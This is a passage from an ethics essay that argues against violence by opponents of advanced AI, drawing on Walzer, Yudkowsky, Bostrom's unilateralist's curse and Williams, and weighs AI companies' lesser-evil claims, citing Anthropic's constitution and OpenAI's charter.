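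Walzer's suspicion of insurgents who claim that terror is their last resort applies well to the attacker. Terror, he wrote, is "ideologically last, not last in an actual series of actions". The attacker lives in a country where Congress and California are considering new controls and where he can vote, campaign and sue. Coady would want us to be equally suspicious of a government that plans an airstrike. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objects that force can be legitimate without the state, as when the English Parliament fought Charles I over norms he had broken. But Parliament, unlike the attacker, was a representative body that argued its case in public.

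Yudkowsky rejects private violence mainly because it would be futile. If anything happened to one executive or researcher, others would take over, and customers would still buy all the chips Nvidia can make. He compares an attacker to a father who kills puppies to cure his child's cancer. However sure the father is of the diagnosis, killing puppies does not cure cancer. In the earlier notation, *q* is zero, so even a very high *p* and *L* cannot justify the act. He adds that violence reduces public sympathy for a movement. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, although the campaigns they studied aimed to change governments or end occupations, not to regulate an industry.

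This argument is convincing, but it should not be the only one against such attacks, because it gives someone who has persuaded himself that his attack is the exception no reason to stop. Altman and everyone else in his house have a right not to be burned, whether or not the attack would slow AI research.

Another problem arises when many people could each take the same drastic action. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. Suppose that an act would do more harm than good, and that 100 people could each carry it out alone. If each has only a 2 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. There is therefore an 87 per cent chance that somebody acts. If the act instead required a majority vote of five of them, the chance of a mistaken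 decision would fall below 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that people err independently, which is often untrue of people who read the same websites.

When several people could each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has overestimated the benefit most. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore advise anyone about to act alone to count it as evidence against acting if others who know the same facts have held back. This advice also applies to a state considering sabotage and a company considering a pivotal act.

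Campaigners against advanced AI have mostly disowned violence when it has occurred. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that police linked to a man once associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group said that he had renounced nonviolence and that it had alerted the police and the companies. After the attack on Altman's house, Yudkowsky wrote that the movement's leaders were "begging their people to not be violent". By Kirby's standard for institutions, a group does not have dirty hands if it takes reasonable care and acts against a violent member.

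Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that in 2015 he himself wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. If developers may describe the danger in these terms, their critics surely may too. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders should tell their followers to behave, but he denies that the possibility of a madman should determine what everyone else may say about a danger.

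### Building it before somebody worse does

Yudkowsky agrees with AI researchers that others would replace them if they resigned, "whether or not you consider it an excuse". Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will do the work with more enthusiasm. Williams did not think it obvious that George should accept, because George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he is not responsible for the other man's.

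AI companies add that they would do the work more safely. Even if they are right, they are exposing billions of people to a risk those people did not accept. Anthropic comes closest to admitting this in its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the character it wants its models to have. Anthropic calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and it apologises to any models it may already have harmed or wronged.

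This is more than most companies admit, and Anthropic offers some repair by promising to preserve the weights of the models it releases. But it apologizes to the models, which is natural in a document about Claude. The people who bear the risk of the bet have a much less speculative claim to an apology, and many of them have never used an AI system.

It is also doubtful that AI developers make a personal sacrifice. In Eggert's account, people with dirty hands gain nothing from the wrong, whereas successful AI developers become very rich. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that all its founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Keeping that pledge would be a real sacrifice, but the founders choose who benefits, and the donation experiments are a reason to be wary of amends that people plan in advance.

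Outside judges are the hardest part to provide. Anthropic has a trust that can appoint directors, and its members hold no shares in the company, but the public can neither elect nor dismiss them. The independent testing that California's advisers recommended would come closer to what Walzer wanted, because the state would set the standards and a company could not end an inspection when it became inconvenient.

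The companies reply that if they stayed out, less careful rivals would take the lead. They say that working at the frontier lets them study the most dangerous systems and speak to lawmakers with authority. They also expect AI to cure diseases, so delay would lead to deaths too. This last reason is not really a dirty-hands argument, because a developer who relies on the benefits alone has nothing to apologise for if he is right. He reasons like Trollope's Lady Carbury, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to introduce the problem of dirty hands. She excuses a swindler because he may create a new world in which "millions will be rich and happy", and she refuses to call what he does evil.

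The lesser-evil reply works only if the careful company makes things better than they would be without it. Yudkowsky denies that it does. According to The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies," researchers warn*, he told the New York Times that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better than the rest of the industry, but that "none of this makes a difference". Even someone much less pessimistic might worry that careful companies speed up the race. Sterri and Skjelbred note that the techniques researchers developed to make models follow human wishes have arguably also made the models profitable. And each company's plea is true only because the others make the same plea. Unlike Walzer's leader, who did not plant the bombs, the developers together create much of the emergency each appeals to. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse, since the company most confident that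 it can control a dangerous system will tend to build it first.

A company that believes its own argument should therefore try to end the situation that makes the argument true, by supporting binding limits on everyone, including itself. It should also be willing to lose the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, another safety-minded project if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Keeping that promise would be a real sacrifice, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival had met the condition.
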